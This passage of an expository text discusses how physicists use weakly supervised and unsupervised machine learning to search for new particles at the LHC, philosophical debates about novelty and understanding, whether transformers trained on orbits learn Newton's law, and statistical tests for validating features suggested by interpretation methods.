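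One way to test a remainder is to train several networks separately and compare the cases where each disagrees with the surrogate. Disagreements caused by random starting weights or by quirks of one training sample should differ from one network to the next. If the networks disagree with the surrogate in the same cases, and are right about such cases in data from another source, the remainder probably contains something that a new quantity could explain.

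## When the class of event itself is new

The physicists who studied W boson jets could label every jet correctly because they knew the particle well enough to simulate it. They can't do this for a particle nobody has thought of. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, points out that no new elementary particle has been found at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) since the Higgs boson, more than a decade ago. CMS and ATLAS are the collider's two large general-purpose detectors. Most searches at both are each tuned to one hypothetical particle, so they can miss a particle that behaves differently.

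In medicine, the missing labels arrive when the hospital learns which patients died, but physicists never learn which collisions produced the new particle, because known processes produce collisions that look the same. Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues (2021) note in *The LHC Olympics 2020* that a single collision often contains no useful information, and that an anomaly shows only in a large collection of them.

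The traditional way to find such an anomaly is the bump hunt. Physicists add up the energy and momentum of the particles from each collision to get a combined mass, and plot how often each mass occurs. Known processes give a smoothly falling curve, and a new particle adds a bump at its own mass. Physicists found the Higgs boson this way. But a rare particle may make a bump too small to see unless most of the ordinary collisions are removed first. A classifier could remove them, if it could be trained without examples of the particle.

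### Training on two mixed samples

Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler proved in *Classification without labels* (2017) that a classifier can learn to separate signal from background without any labelled events. It needs two samples with different shares of signal, but the shares don't have to be known.

Let *s*(*x*) be the probability density of signal events with measured properties *x*, and *b*(*x*) the density of background events. If a fraction *f*₁ of the first sample and *f*₂ of the second is signal, the densities of the two samples are

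*p*₁(*x*) = *f*₁ *s*(*x*) + (1 − *f*₁) *b*(*x*)

*p*₂(*x*) = *f*₂ *s*(*x*) + (1 − *f*₂) *b*(*x*)

The best possible classifier for signal against background ranks events by the likelihood ratio *L* = *s*(*x*)/*b*(*x*), which is how much more typical an event is of signal than of background. The best possible classifier for telling the two samples apart ranks events by *p*₁/*p*₂. Dividing both densities by *b*(*x*) gives

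*p*₁/*p*₂ = (*f*₁*L* + 1 − *f*₁) / (*f*₂*L* + 1 − *f*₂)

The slope of this expression with respect to *L* is (*f*₁ − *f*₂) / (*f*₂*L* + 1 − *f*₂)². The denominator is a square, so the slope is positive whenever *f*₁ is larger than *f*₂. An event with a higher *L* therefore has a higher *p*₁/*p*₂, and the two classifiers rank events in the same order.

If 10% of the first sample and 1% of the second are signal, the ratio for an event with *L* = 10 is (1 + 0.9) / (0.1 + 0.99), or about 1.74.

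| *L* | *p*₁/*p*₂ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 5.48 |

The order of events stays the same, but the differences shrink, which makes them harder to learn from a limited number of events. With 1% signal in the first sample and none in the second, an event with *L* = 10 has a ratio of only 1.09. With 0.1% signal, the ratio is 1.009, meaning such events are 0.9% more common in the first sample. The theorem guarantees the best classifier only with unlimited data.

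Metodiev and his co-authors warned that their method doesn't apply if one of the classes is absent from the data, as may happen in a search for exotic particles. Physicists have since adapted it to such searches by using mass to make the two samples. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) describes several versions for collisions that produce two jets. One sample contains collisions whose two jets have a combined mass within a chosen window, and the other contains collisions with masses just outside it. If a particle exists with a mass inside the window, the first sample has more signal. The classifier uses properties of the jets, such as the number of separate clumps, or prongs. The team then selects the collisions with the highest scores, often the top 1%, and looks for a bump in the distribution of their masses. It repeats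 this for up to twelve overlapping windows.

If there is no new particle, *f*₁ and *f*₂ are both zero, the ratio is 1 everywhere, and the classifier can learn only random fluctuations. These could produce a false bump, so the team scores each collision with classifiers that were not trained on it.

### How a search can create its own bump

The derivation assumes that signal looks the same in both samples, and that background does too. The assumption about signal causes little trouble if nearly all of it lies inside the window. The one about background matters more. If background looks different in the two samples, then with no signal at all the ratio becomes

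*p*₁/*p*₂ = *b*₁(*x*) / *b*₂(*x*)

which is no longer 1, and the classifier will learn the difference.

Jet momentum is an obvious source of this error, because heavier pairs of jets tend to have more of it. Suppose a window contains 100,000 background collisions, and the classifier has learned to give higher scores to collisions with the momentum typical of that window. A cut that keeps 1% of the collisions outside the window might then keep 1.2% of those inside, so the physicists would expect about 1,000 collisions in the window and find 1,200. Chance would typically move the count by about 32, the square root of 1,000. The surplus is therefore more than six standard deviations, above the usual threshold of five for claiming a discovery. Scoring only collisions the classifier wasn't trained on wouldn't help, because momentum and mass are correlated in those too.

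Momentum is a shortcut because it predicts the mass window but is unrelated to any new particle. The CMS team saw the effect in simulated collisions that contained no signal, where an uncorrected classifier badly distorted the mass curve. They largely removed it by weighting the training collisions so that momentum had the same distribution in both samples. Another version, CATHODE, trains a generative model on collisions outside the window and uses it to produce artificial background inside the window, including the way jet properties change with mass. Reweighting removes only the differences that someone has thought of, and CATHODE works only if its generative model interpolates correctly from the masses on either side.

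### Scores for what is rare or hard to compress

An autoencoder needs no second sample. It compresses a jet into a short code and rebuilds the jet from that code, and the error in the rebuilt jet is the anomaly score. The autoencoder at CMS compresses the three momentum components of up to 100 particles to 12 numbers. It learns to rebuild ordinary jets accurately, so a large error suggests that a jet is unusual.

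But an unusual jet is not always a sign of something new, and a new phenomenon can produce jets that look ordinary. Suppose signal jets resemble a pattern that makes up 5% of ordinary jets, and raise its share in the data to 5.5%. A classifier trained on mixed samples could detect the surplus. The autoencoder gives those jets low scores, because its training data included many examples of the pattern and it rebuilds them well. It may give a high score to a pattern unrelated to anything new that occurs once in 10,000 jets. At CMS, the scores also rose with the mass, partly because heavy pairs are rare, so the team had to let the cut-off vary with mass to avoid another artificial bump.

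Whether an autoencoder flags an event can depend on the event's complexity as well as its rarity. Boge and de Regt describe an example in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*. In early tests on simulated data, autoencoders trained mostly on ordinary jets were good at flagging jets from top quarks, even when up to 10% of the training jets came from top quarks. Finke and colleagues then trained an autoencoder on top-quark jets and used it to flag ordinary ones, and it did worse than picking jets at random. Top-quark jets have more structure, so they are harder to compress. The autoencoder had probably learned to rebuild simple images, and the early tests happened to use a complex anomaly.

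Fraser and colleagues tried different ways of training the autoencoder and measuring its error, and found that each combination suited different anomalies. They concluded that "one cannot optimize without a signal model in mind".

Autoencoders are still useful where mixed samples can't easily replace them. The LHC produces collisions 40 million times a second, and the detector's first filter, the trigger, has a few microseconds to select which ones to keep. The rest are lost permanently. Vami reports that two anomaly detectors in the CMS trigger, AXOL1TL and CICADA, selected more than four billion collisions in 2024. Known particles such as the Z boson stand out clearly among the collisions AXOL1TL kept, which Vami takes as evidence that it concentrates on what physicists would find interesting. This is better evidence that AXOL1TL tends to select rare, energetic collisions, and a new particle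 whose collisions were neither rare nor energetic would still be lost.

### Hidden and injected signals

Nobody can check these methods against a real unknown particle, so physicists mix simulated events, called an injected signal, into the background. This gives them a known right answer to test against, as other researchers had when they planted features in X-rays and climate maps.

In the LHC Olympics of 2020, Kasieczka and colleagues gave participants a practice dataset with a labelled signal, then three "black boxes" of a million simulated collisions each, without saying whether the boxes contained a new particle. More than a dozen teams submitted results. They had to state how likely the data were if there was no new particle, describe any particle they found, and estimate how many signal events each box contained.

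| Box | Hidden content |
|---|---|
| 1 | 834 events from a particle of 3.823 TeV that decays into two lighter new particles |
| 2 | no signal |
| 3 | 3,200 events from a particle of 4.2 TeV that decays in two different ways |

(A TeV is a unit of energy also used for mass, and 1 TeV is roughly the mass of a thousand protons.) The organisers made the signal in Box 1 too small to stand out in a plain bump hunt. Box 2 was a negative control, with no signal. In Box 3, a team that found only one of the two decays would not have seen a significant excess. The organisers also changed the simulation settings between datasets, so that a classifier could not succeed just by memorising the background in the practice data.

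One of those changes, a setting used for Box 1, accidentally created a bump-like feature in the background, which one team flagged as anomalous. The team was right that something was odd, but the feature came from the simulation program, and the organisers could tell only because they had chosen the settings. The team's method modelled each jet as coming from one of a few unknown types. On the practice data, it recovered the masses of both lighter particles when 10% or 1% of the events were signal, but it did considerably worse below 0.1%, and signal made up 0.08% of the events in Box 1.

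The CMS team also injected signals, and reran the whole search each time, including the training. The training must be rerun because a classifier that learns from mixed samples improves as the amount of signal grows. They compared their methods on a signal with two prongs in each jet and another with three. All the methods beat a plain bump hunt on both signals, although none was best on both. A conventional selection for two-prong jets did well on the two-prong signal but did worse than no selection on the three-prong one. A search tuned to the exact signal performed better than all the others.

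This is good evidence that the methods can find particles they were not designed around, but the benchmarks were not entirely independent of the methods. The team chose one of CATHODE's inputs because it worked for a broader set of signals, and combined the scores of two jets in the way that worked most reliably across the benchmark signals. Another method, QUAK, trains on simulations of those signals as a loose guide to what a new particle might look like. The methods could perform worse on a signal that played no part in these decisions.

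All the benchmarks also come from existing theories, and all involve a heavy particle with a sharply defined mass that ends up as two jets. Injecting more of them can't show how the search would handle a particle with a broad range of masses, or one whose traces the chosen jet properties don't capture. A successful injection also doesn't test for false alarms, which requires data without a signal, like Box 2. If the real data already contain an unknown particle, adding an artificial one biases the measurement, although the CMS team judged this bias acceptable.

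### What the searches found

ATLAS published the first search with mixed samples in 2020, using only the masses of the two jets as inputs, and a later version used six properties of the jets' internal structure. ATLAS has also run several searches with autoencoders. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection in LHC Collider Searches* (2025) presents these searches as a complement to searches built on a specific theory, which have little sensitivity to more than one process. None of the anomaly searches at ATLAS or CMS has found a new particle.

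CMS applied its methods to collisions recorded from 2016 to 2018. In the results Vami reports, the "local" significance of an excess is how surprising it would be if physicists had looked only at that mass with that method.

| Method | What it compares | Largest local excess | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATHODE-b | data with generated background, including signs of b quarks | 2.9σ | 2.3 TeV |
| QUAK | data with simulated background and example signals | 2.6σ | 4.7 TeV |
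| VAE-QR | each jet with its rebuilt version | 2.3σ | 4.9 TeV |
| CATHODE | data with generated background | 2.2σ | 2.3 TeV |
| Tag N' Train | jets whose partner looks anomalous with other jets | at most 1.5σ | |
| CWoLa Hunting | data inside the mass window with data outside | at most 1.5σ | |

At a single mass with a single method, an excess of at least 2.9σ would arise by chance about 1 time in 500. Six selections at a dozen masses each make about 70 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one excess that large would be about 1 in 8. The tests overlap, so this is only a rough guide, but 2.9σ is unremarkable for a search of this size.

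The excess at 2.3 TeV deserves little extra weight for being found by two methods, because CATHODE and CATHODE-b differ only in two added inputs and were likely to agree. The fact that other methods missed an excess is also not a good reason to dismiss it. In a test with simulated two-prong signal, CATHODE selected half of the signal events, and CWoLa Hunting selected only 4% of those. Schuster and Boge's advice to trust explanations that agree is hard to apply here, because methods can all work and still select different events.

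The searches did rule out some possibilities. CMS set the first limits on most of the hypothetical particles it tested, because nobody had run a dedicated search for them in that mass range. Sensitivity improved most for a particle whose decay leaves six prongs in each jet, which CMS could have discovered at less than a sixth of the production rate that a plain bump hunt requires.

### A rehearsal with the top quark

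The CMS Collaboration had no discovery to explain, so it practised on a known particle, the top quark. Pairs of top quarks made up about 1% of a sample of two-jet collisions in the relevant mass range. The team split the sample by the mass of one jet in each collision and trained a classifier on the properties of the other jet, using unlabelled real data. In two of the three mass windows they tried, the most anomalous 0.1% of jets clearly contained a large share of top quarks. The best of these classifiers came within about 15% of one trained on labelled simulations in how much it strengthened the signal. The third window, 65–150 GeV, was poorly aligned with the top quark's mass of about 173 GeV, and the classifier did not learn to recognise top quarks there.

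The team then examined what the classifier had found, as they would after a real discovery. They took the 1% of jets with the highest scores, replaced one property of each with the value from a randomly chosen jet, and measured how much the scores changed. Jet mass, signs of a b quark and a measure of three-prong structure mattered most. They also compared the high-scoring jets with all jets in the same mass range. The high-scoring jets tended to contain a b quark and three prongs, and their masses peaked near the top quark's mass.

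That is a correct description of a top quark, and nobody had told the classifier what a top quark is. But the classifier could use only the properties physicists had listed, and they had chosen those because such properties distinguish known particles. The number of particles in each jet also affected the scores, yet its distribution was much the same in high-scoring jets as in others. The team suggests that the classifier used this number only in combination with something else, which comparing its distributions wouldn't reveal.

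The high-scoring sample is also biased, because the classifier selects background jets that resemble the signal. This makes it hard to measure the new particle's properties exactly. The collaboration's paper gives a mass of about 190 GeV from the uncalibrated distribution, whereas Vami's summary of the same study gives about 173 GeV. We can tell which figure is closer because the top quark's mass is already known, but a new particle would have no known mass for comparison.

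### Whether old concepts can lead to new ones

Some philosophers think that the concepts built into a model limit how new its findings can be. Champion's *Strong Novelty Regained* traces this view to Ratti, who wrote about biology, and to earlier work by Boge. Ratti argues that machine learning can't change a field's basic concepts, because researchers need those concepts to label the training examples or, if there are no labels, to interpret the groups the program finds. Boge accepts that a network might prompt a radical change, but thinks this unlikely in a field with little theory to guide interpretation, unless the right geniuses are around to make the connection.

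Champion reconstructs the shared argument like this:

- strong novelty is a change in how scientists conceptualise a phenomenon
- a model designed with existing concepts of the phenomenon doesn't produce a significant change of that kind
- so building existing concepts into a model limits strong novelty

Champion rejects both premises. Conceptual change is only one way for a finding to matter. A finding can also surprise scientists, show them a use for something they had overlooked, or answer a question they did not know to ask. And a label may identify a phenomenon without covering the part that scientists don't understand. For example, the network that predicted aftershocks learned from labels that recorded where aftershocks had occurred, but not how they relate to the main earthquake.

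The aftershock example shows that labels can allow for a new idea, but it is a poor example of a network supplying one, because the same team had already tested the stress measures the network pointed to. Particle searches are a better example of Champion's point about labels. In mixed-sample training, the label records only whether a collision's mass lies inside a window and does not describe the new particle. Vami notes that the CMS search assumes nothing about the identity or spin of the lighter particles that produce the jets.

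Ratti's point about interpretation is harder to answer. The CMS physicists described their anomaly as a jet with a certain mass, three prongs and a b quark, all existing concepts. Those were enough to describe a top quark, and would probably be enough for many new particles. If a new phenomenon did not fit existing concepts, the search might still register an excess, but the description would leave out whatever was new about it.

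Boge has suggested a stricter standard, based on use novelty. A prediction is use-novel if nobody used the predicted fact to build the theory or model. Boge applies this to phenomena about which the training and design included no information. The top-quark rehearsal fails that standard even though it used no labels, because the physicists knew about the particle when they chose the inputs and the mass windows. A new particle in the main search could meet the standard. But the design assumes a bump in the mass, so the search could find an unexpected particle more easily than something that isn't a particle.

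### Discovery without understanding

An excess could be real and reproducible without anyone knowing what causes it. Boge and de Regt ask whether that would count as progress in understanding. On de Regt's account, scientists understand a phenomenon only if they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and doesn't contradict itself. One sign that a theory is intelligible is that scientists can see roughly what follows from it without doing exact calculations. A neural network that flags collisions doesn't provide such a theory, so it could contribute to a discovery that nobody understands.

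Kästner and Crook disagree because they think that partly understanding a complex but accurate model can teach scientists more about a phenomenon than fully understanding a simple model that is wrong. Boge and de Regt reply that this is no longer true when the model is a complete black box, because scientists then no longer understand what would happen if conditions changed.

Barman and colleagues proposed a test that helps locate the disagreement. It grades understanding by whether someone can answer questions about what a phenomenon is, why it occurs, and what would happen if something were different. The analysis of the top-quark jets answered "what" questions. Explaining why those jets have three prongs, or predicting what else a top quark should do, takes a theory that the classifier didn't provide. Discovery without understanding can still lead to further research, because a physicist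 with an unexplained excess could use the "what" answers to design the next measurement.

Boge and de Regt are more doubtful that machine learning can make such discoveries. They see a trade-off. A method that assumes little about the anomaly is unreliable, as the autoencoders were. Adding theory makes the method more reliable and its findings easier to understand, but the findings then match something physicists already expected, so they are no longer really anomalies.

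Their evidence comes mainly from autoencoders, and the mixed-sample methods weaken the conclusion. Those methods found top quarks in real data without any simulated signal to learn from. They have to assume something about where the signal will be concentrated, but assuming that the particle has a definite mass is far less specific than having a theory of it. The trade-off remains, though. CATHODE-b, which adds two scores for b quarks to CATHODE's inputs, did better in the tests for signals with b quarks and worse for the others. Adding inputs opens a search to more kinds of particle, but every irrelevant input makes the particle harder to find, and choosing which to leave out requires some idea of what the particle is like.

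## Testing whether the pattern is real

The CMS physicists could check their description of the anomalous jets because they already knew about the top quark. With a new phenomenon, researchers may have an accurate network and a correct explanation of which feature it relies on, but no existing knowledge they can use to check whether that feature is related to the phenomenon. Oh and Jin argue that accuracy and a correct explanation are not enough to show that it is, however good both become.

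### Why accuracy and faithfulness are not enough

Reliability and faithfulness don't use any information about how the phenomenon works, so they can't show that the model works the same way. Oh and Jin support this with three cases, each harder to detect than the last.

The easiest case is the COVID-19 networks that relied on the markers in chest X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed this reliance by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image, which changed the score far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The heatmaps had therefore correctly shown that the networks used the markers, but they highlighted the markers in the same way as cloudy areas in the lungs, so identifying the markers as a shortcut required outside knowledge.

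A shortcut could hold everywhere researchers can test. Suppose that the way staff position patients for an X-ray correlates with the diagnosis in every available hospital. To find out whether a network responds to the position or the disease, researchers would first have to suspect positioning, then either edit an image so that the two disagree or find a ward that positions every patient the same way.

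Finally, Oh and Jin imagine a model that is right about every possible input and uses no shortcut. Such a model can still work differently from the phenomenon, because many mechanisms can produce the same results. For example, a triangular stack of cans has one can in the top row, two in the next and *n* in the bottom row. One program finds the total by adding up the rows, and another calculates *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Both are right for every *n*, but someone who had only the second program and a perfect explanation of it would learn about a multiplication that plays no part in stacking cans.

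Designers can reduce the problem by building in causal assumptions that limit the kinds of mechanism a network can learn. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a network may describe the phenomenon correctly. But the designers supplied the causal structure themselves, and it doesn't determine how the network carries out each step.

Oh and Jin reject claims about how a phenomenon actually works if the claims rest only on accuracy and faithfulness. A critic could object that this is too strict, because two scientific theories can also fit the same data and explain it differently. But Oh and Jin still allow claims about how the phenomenon might work, provided there is some support from existing theory, from similar systems that people already understand, or from an experiment. They leave open how much support is enough.

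### What philosophers think is missing

Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, thinks scientists can learn about the world from a model without knowing how it works inside. In her view, the obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of good evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. It doesn't matter how somebody programs the model, as long as there is evidence about how people really choose where to live.

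Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, agree that evidence is necessary but doubt that it is sufficient. AlphaFold has excellent evidence behind it, since it learned from about 170,000 known protein structures, but they quote the science writer Philip Ball's remark that it "doesn't so much solve the protein-folding problem as evade it".

Part of this disagreement is about the word "understanding". Someone can learn a great deal about which shapes proteins take without learning why proteins fold into them. Sullivan's position is plausible for the first kind of understanding and much harder to defend for the second.

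Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, sets out what the second kind requires. To understand why something happens, a person needs:

- an explanation, for instance one that contains a law, a cause or a mechanism, without irrelevant information
- the explanation to be correct, at least in its central points
- to accept it
- to be able to reason with it, for example about what would happen if the conditions changed slightly
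- a justification for accepting it

Beisbart applies the list to networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their designers used hardly any knowledge of the weather. A forecaster who uses such a network to predict a storm knows that it will happen but not why. Even if the network contains an explanation, she typically has no way to know that it does, so she can't accept it or reason with it. Most of the conditions therefore fail. But Beisbart is describing someone who only uses an ordinary network's output, and he accepts that scientists can extract useful information from a network in a longer investigation.

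Yao and Hagar (2023), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, consider scientists who do try to adopt a network's features. They stress that scientists have to choose among many features in the network, in the explanation and in the world, as the two teams did with the peaks and voids in maps of matter. They see such features as useful guides for further research but not as evidence about the phenomenon.

Boge and Mosig are more optimistic. They think an interpretation method can lead to a real scientific explanation if researchers use it to find patterns in the data and then infer what produces those patterns. This requires knowing which features the network picked up, but not how it computes them. The resulting explanation must be testable, like any other in science. Their view is compatible with Yao and Hagar's caution, because the test provides the evidence that the feature alone does not.

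### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion is a good test case for these arguments because the right law has been known for centuries. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tests whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

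Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would go next. It chose each coordinate from 7,000 intervals, so it was technically a classifier. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

The team then trained the network further on small datasets in which the right answer depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should give similar answers for situations in which these quantities are similar. This network often gave different answers when the quantities were very similar, and similar answers when they were very different.

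They also trained it to predict the force on a planet, and used symbolic regression to find the formula its answers followed. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. The network's answers followed a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems:

| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
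|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

A comparison model given the true masses and distances produced answers that followed Newton's law in all five samples, so the search for formulas could find that law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb. They found something similar with networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. These networks often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was all they were trained to do.

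Two replies in 2026 disputed what the orbit result means. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to the 7,000 intervals. Each interval starts as a random list of numbers, so at first nothing in the network indicates that neighbouring intervals are close together in space. Even after training, Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86. A network can't calculate an inverse-square force accurately from imprecise distances.

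They trained new networks on simpler orbits with continuous coordinates, and varied how many past positions each network could use. Then they tested how accurately a linear formula could read two kinds of quantity from the internal activity:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The result makes sense, because over a short time step *t*, Newtonian mechanics gives

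next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × *t*²

A network that receives only two positions has to compute the acceleration (force divided by mass) or something equivalent. With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

The networks given more past positions also predicted better, so a researcher who chose the most accurate network would have found Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's force. Planets do move in ellipses, so this network hadn't learned a shortcut, but the ellipses don't explain why planets move that way. Liu and colleagues got the force by limiting the network to two positions, because they knew the form of Newton's equations. They supplied the structure themselves, as Oh and Jin describe. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they had to know in advance which quantities to look for.

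In the other reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the test's further training can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to measure. They instead left the networks' weights unchanged and fitted only a linear formula to the internal activity. In simulations of orbits and fluids that differed from the training data, this method recovered known physical relations, including the inverse-square law, with correlations above 0.90 in some tests. After further training, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. When they repeated the orbit experiment, the extra training made the network discard speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and rely on mass, which stays constant. This fits the strange formulas from the original study, since three of the five contain a mass but no distance.

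Internò and colleagues give a good reason not to treat the strange formulas as a record of what the original network had learned. But reading a quantity from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues had already raised this objection, and Liu and colleagues' figures illustrate it, because both the force and the ellipse can be read fairly well from either kind of network. To find out which one a network uses, researchers would have to change one quantity inside it and see whether the predicted orbit changes accordingly.

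### When more of the same data can't help

The dispute so far has been about what a network learned. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, show that the data may not contain the answer for any network to find. They compare two laws that pull an object towards a centre. With suitable units, the strength of the pull at distance *r* is

gravity: 1/*r*²

spring: *r*

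At a distance of 1, both laws give a pull of 1, so an object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 moves in the same circle at the same speed under either. Even with an endless, perfectly accurate recording of that circle, we could not tell which law is at work.

Now release the object from rest at a distance of 2. Gravity pulls it with a strength of 1/4 and the spring with a strength of 2, so after 0.4 units of time its distance from the centre differs by about 0.138 between the two laws. Suppose each measurement of the distance has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A researcher who averages the measurements and picks the law with the closer prediction will be wrong this often:

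| Number of measurements | Circular orbit | Release from rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 8% |
| 9 | 50% | 2% |

Repeating the circular-orbit measurement doesn't help. Nine measurements of the other experiment nearly settle the question, but only because there are two named laws to choose between. Learning a law without candidates takes far more experiments. Yuan and Liu prove this for a broad class of laws, restricted only in how steeply they can vary. For an object moving in a plane, reducing the average squared error to a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 times as many experiments in the worst case. This is a good argument for using explanations as Yao and Hagar suggest. A hypothesis from a network isn't evidence, but researchers can use it to choose an experiment that needs few measurements.

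### Tests from weakest to strongest

Researchers can test a proposed feature in several ways, listed below roughly from least to most informative. The order is approximate because a well-designed test early in the list can be more informative than a careless one later in it.

| Test | What it mainly rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample from the same source | patterns that arose by chance | shortcuts found throughout that source |
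| New sites and instruments | quirks of one hospital or machine | shortcuts that all the sites share |
| Removal of suspected confounders | the confounders on the list | confounders nobody thought of |
| Negative control | causes that would also affect the control | causes specific to the main outcome |
| Measuring the feature without the model | artefacts of the network or the interpretation method | a real feature that merely accompanies the phenomenon |
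| Teaching people to use the feature | descriptions too vague to apply | shortcuts that people can see |
| Changing the feature in an experiment | confounders, including unknown ones | a wrong idea of why the change works |

### Many guesses and a fresh sample

Interpretation methods make it easy to come up with hypotheses. A few people looking at heatmaps or morphs can list 20 possible features in an afternoon, and some will seem to work by luck. Suppose that all 20 are worthless and that researchers test each one at the usual 5% level. This means that a worthless feature has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, then

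chance that none passes = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

chance that at least one passes = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If 20 worthless features are each tested at the 5% significance level, one will pass on average. The chance that at least one passes is lower if the features overlap. For example, if all 20 were the same measurement under different names, that chance would be only 5%.

One solution is to divide the threshold by the number of candidates, so that each has to pass at 0.05/20 = 0.25%. Another is to retest every feature that passes on a second fresh sample. A worthless feature has a 0.05 × 0.05 chance of passing both tests, which is also 0.25%. Either way, the chance that any of 20 worthless features passes falls to about 5%. But stricter testing also misses more real features. If a real feature has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only a 64% chance of passing both.

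The calculation works only if researchers count every guess, including those they dropped after a quick look at the data. They also need to test the guesses on samples they didn't use to form them. The lockbox in the heart study protected the network's results in this way.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari and colleagues trained a network to tell men's retinas from women's in photographs, which eye doctors don't know how to do. As with Vedaldi's mammograms, the label is reliable and the features were unknown, but nobody has to wait years for the outcome. After looking at the output of interpretation methods, they wrote down 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas. Nine were statistically significant in an independent dataset, and five of those nine were significant again in a second one.

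If all 14 features had been worthless, fewer than one would have passed the first round on average, so luck is a poor explanation for the result. The second round was still useful, because four of the nine features that passed the first round failed the second. These four may have been false, or real but too weak to detect twice.

The five differences that survived testing may amount to only two. In men's eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. These four measurements may all reflect one difference in the extent of the vessels, since a longer network will usually have more branches. The other difference was that the area around the optic nerve was darker in men.

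### New sites, confounders and negative controls

Testing at new sites can expose shortcuts that vary from place to place, as it did for the COVID-19 networks, but not shortcuts that are the same everywhere, such as the patient positioning that Oh and Jin describe. For the strongest test, researchers should choose sites that differ in whatever they suspect the classifier is using as a shortcut. One hospital with a different scanner and protocol from those used for the training data may be more informative than ten hospitals with the same ones.

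Testing with a new instrument can also resolve an ambiguity that testing with new patients can't. Yuan and Liu point out that if the sensor's sensitivity is unknown, a change in physical scale can be hidden by an opposite change in sensitivity. For example, an object that moves twice as far in front of a sensor half as sensitive produces the same readings. Measuring a known reference object would distinguish the two cases.

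When researchers suspect a particular confounder, they can remove its influence by comparing cases that are alike in that respect. Suppose that a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for 80% of its sick patients and 20% of its healthy ones. The portable machine produces a faint texture in 50% of its images and the fixed machine in 10%, whatever the patient's health. The texture then appears in

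sick patients: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

healthy patients: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

A network could use this difference to make its predictions, and an explanation would correctly identify the texture as what the network used. But among images from the same machine, the texture appears equally often for sick and healthy patients, so its apparent connection with disease disappears.

Comparing patients within each machine is possible only if someone thought to record which machine staff used. The comparison can also hide some of the real difference between the sick and the healthy. If staff use the portable machine for patients who are too ill to stand, the choice of machine partly reflects how ill they are, so controlling for the machine also removes some of the effect of illness.

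A negative control can reveal a confounder that nobody has identified. If the mammogram network's unknown texture also predicted which women later broke a wrist, researchers would suspect that it reflected age, general health or the choice of clinic, without having to know which. In the heart study, the network performed poorly on arrests that had not started with a dangerous rhythm, which was evidence that it did more than recognise very ill people.

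Researchers have to choose the control carefully. A texture caused by the scanner might predict cancer but not broken wrists if staff send only suspected cancer patients to that scanner. The texture would then pass the control even though it is a shortcut. A real feature can fail if the same biological process affects both outcomes. The control group also has to be large, because a pattern can go undetected in a few dozen people.

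### Measuring the feature without the model

Once people can describe a feature, they can try to measure it without the network. The heart team did this by calculating the slur directly from ordinary ECGs. A successful measurement shows that the feature isn't an artifact of the network or the interpretation method.

*A Framework for Falsifiable Explanations of Machine Learning Models* (Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues, 2021) makes testability part of the definition of an explanation. The researchers used infrared microscopy, which images tissue without dyes, and trained a network whose internal activity forms a map over each sample. In their framework, an explanation is a hypothesis that connects the map to the tissue and could turn out to be false, so the map alone doesn't count as one. They hypothesised that high activity corresponds to tumour and associated structures, and tested this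 by staining the tissue, a standard laboratory technique that uses dyes to make different structures visible.

The stain is independent of the network, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a heatmap. But the team had designed the network to locate tumours, and pathologists already know what tumours look like under the microscope, so the study demonstrates the procedure on a familiar phenomenon. If a heatmap highlighted tissue that looked normal, researchers would have to guess what was different about it before they could choose a stain.

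Boge and Mosig later used this framework to support their view that explanations should be testable. Mosig also co-wrote the original study, so this isn't an independent endorsement.

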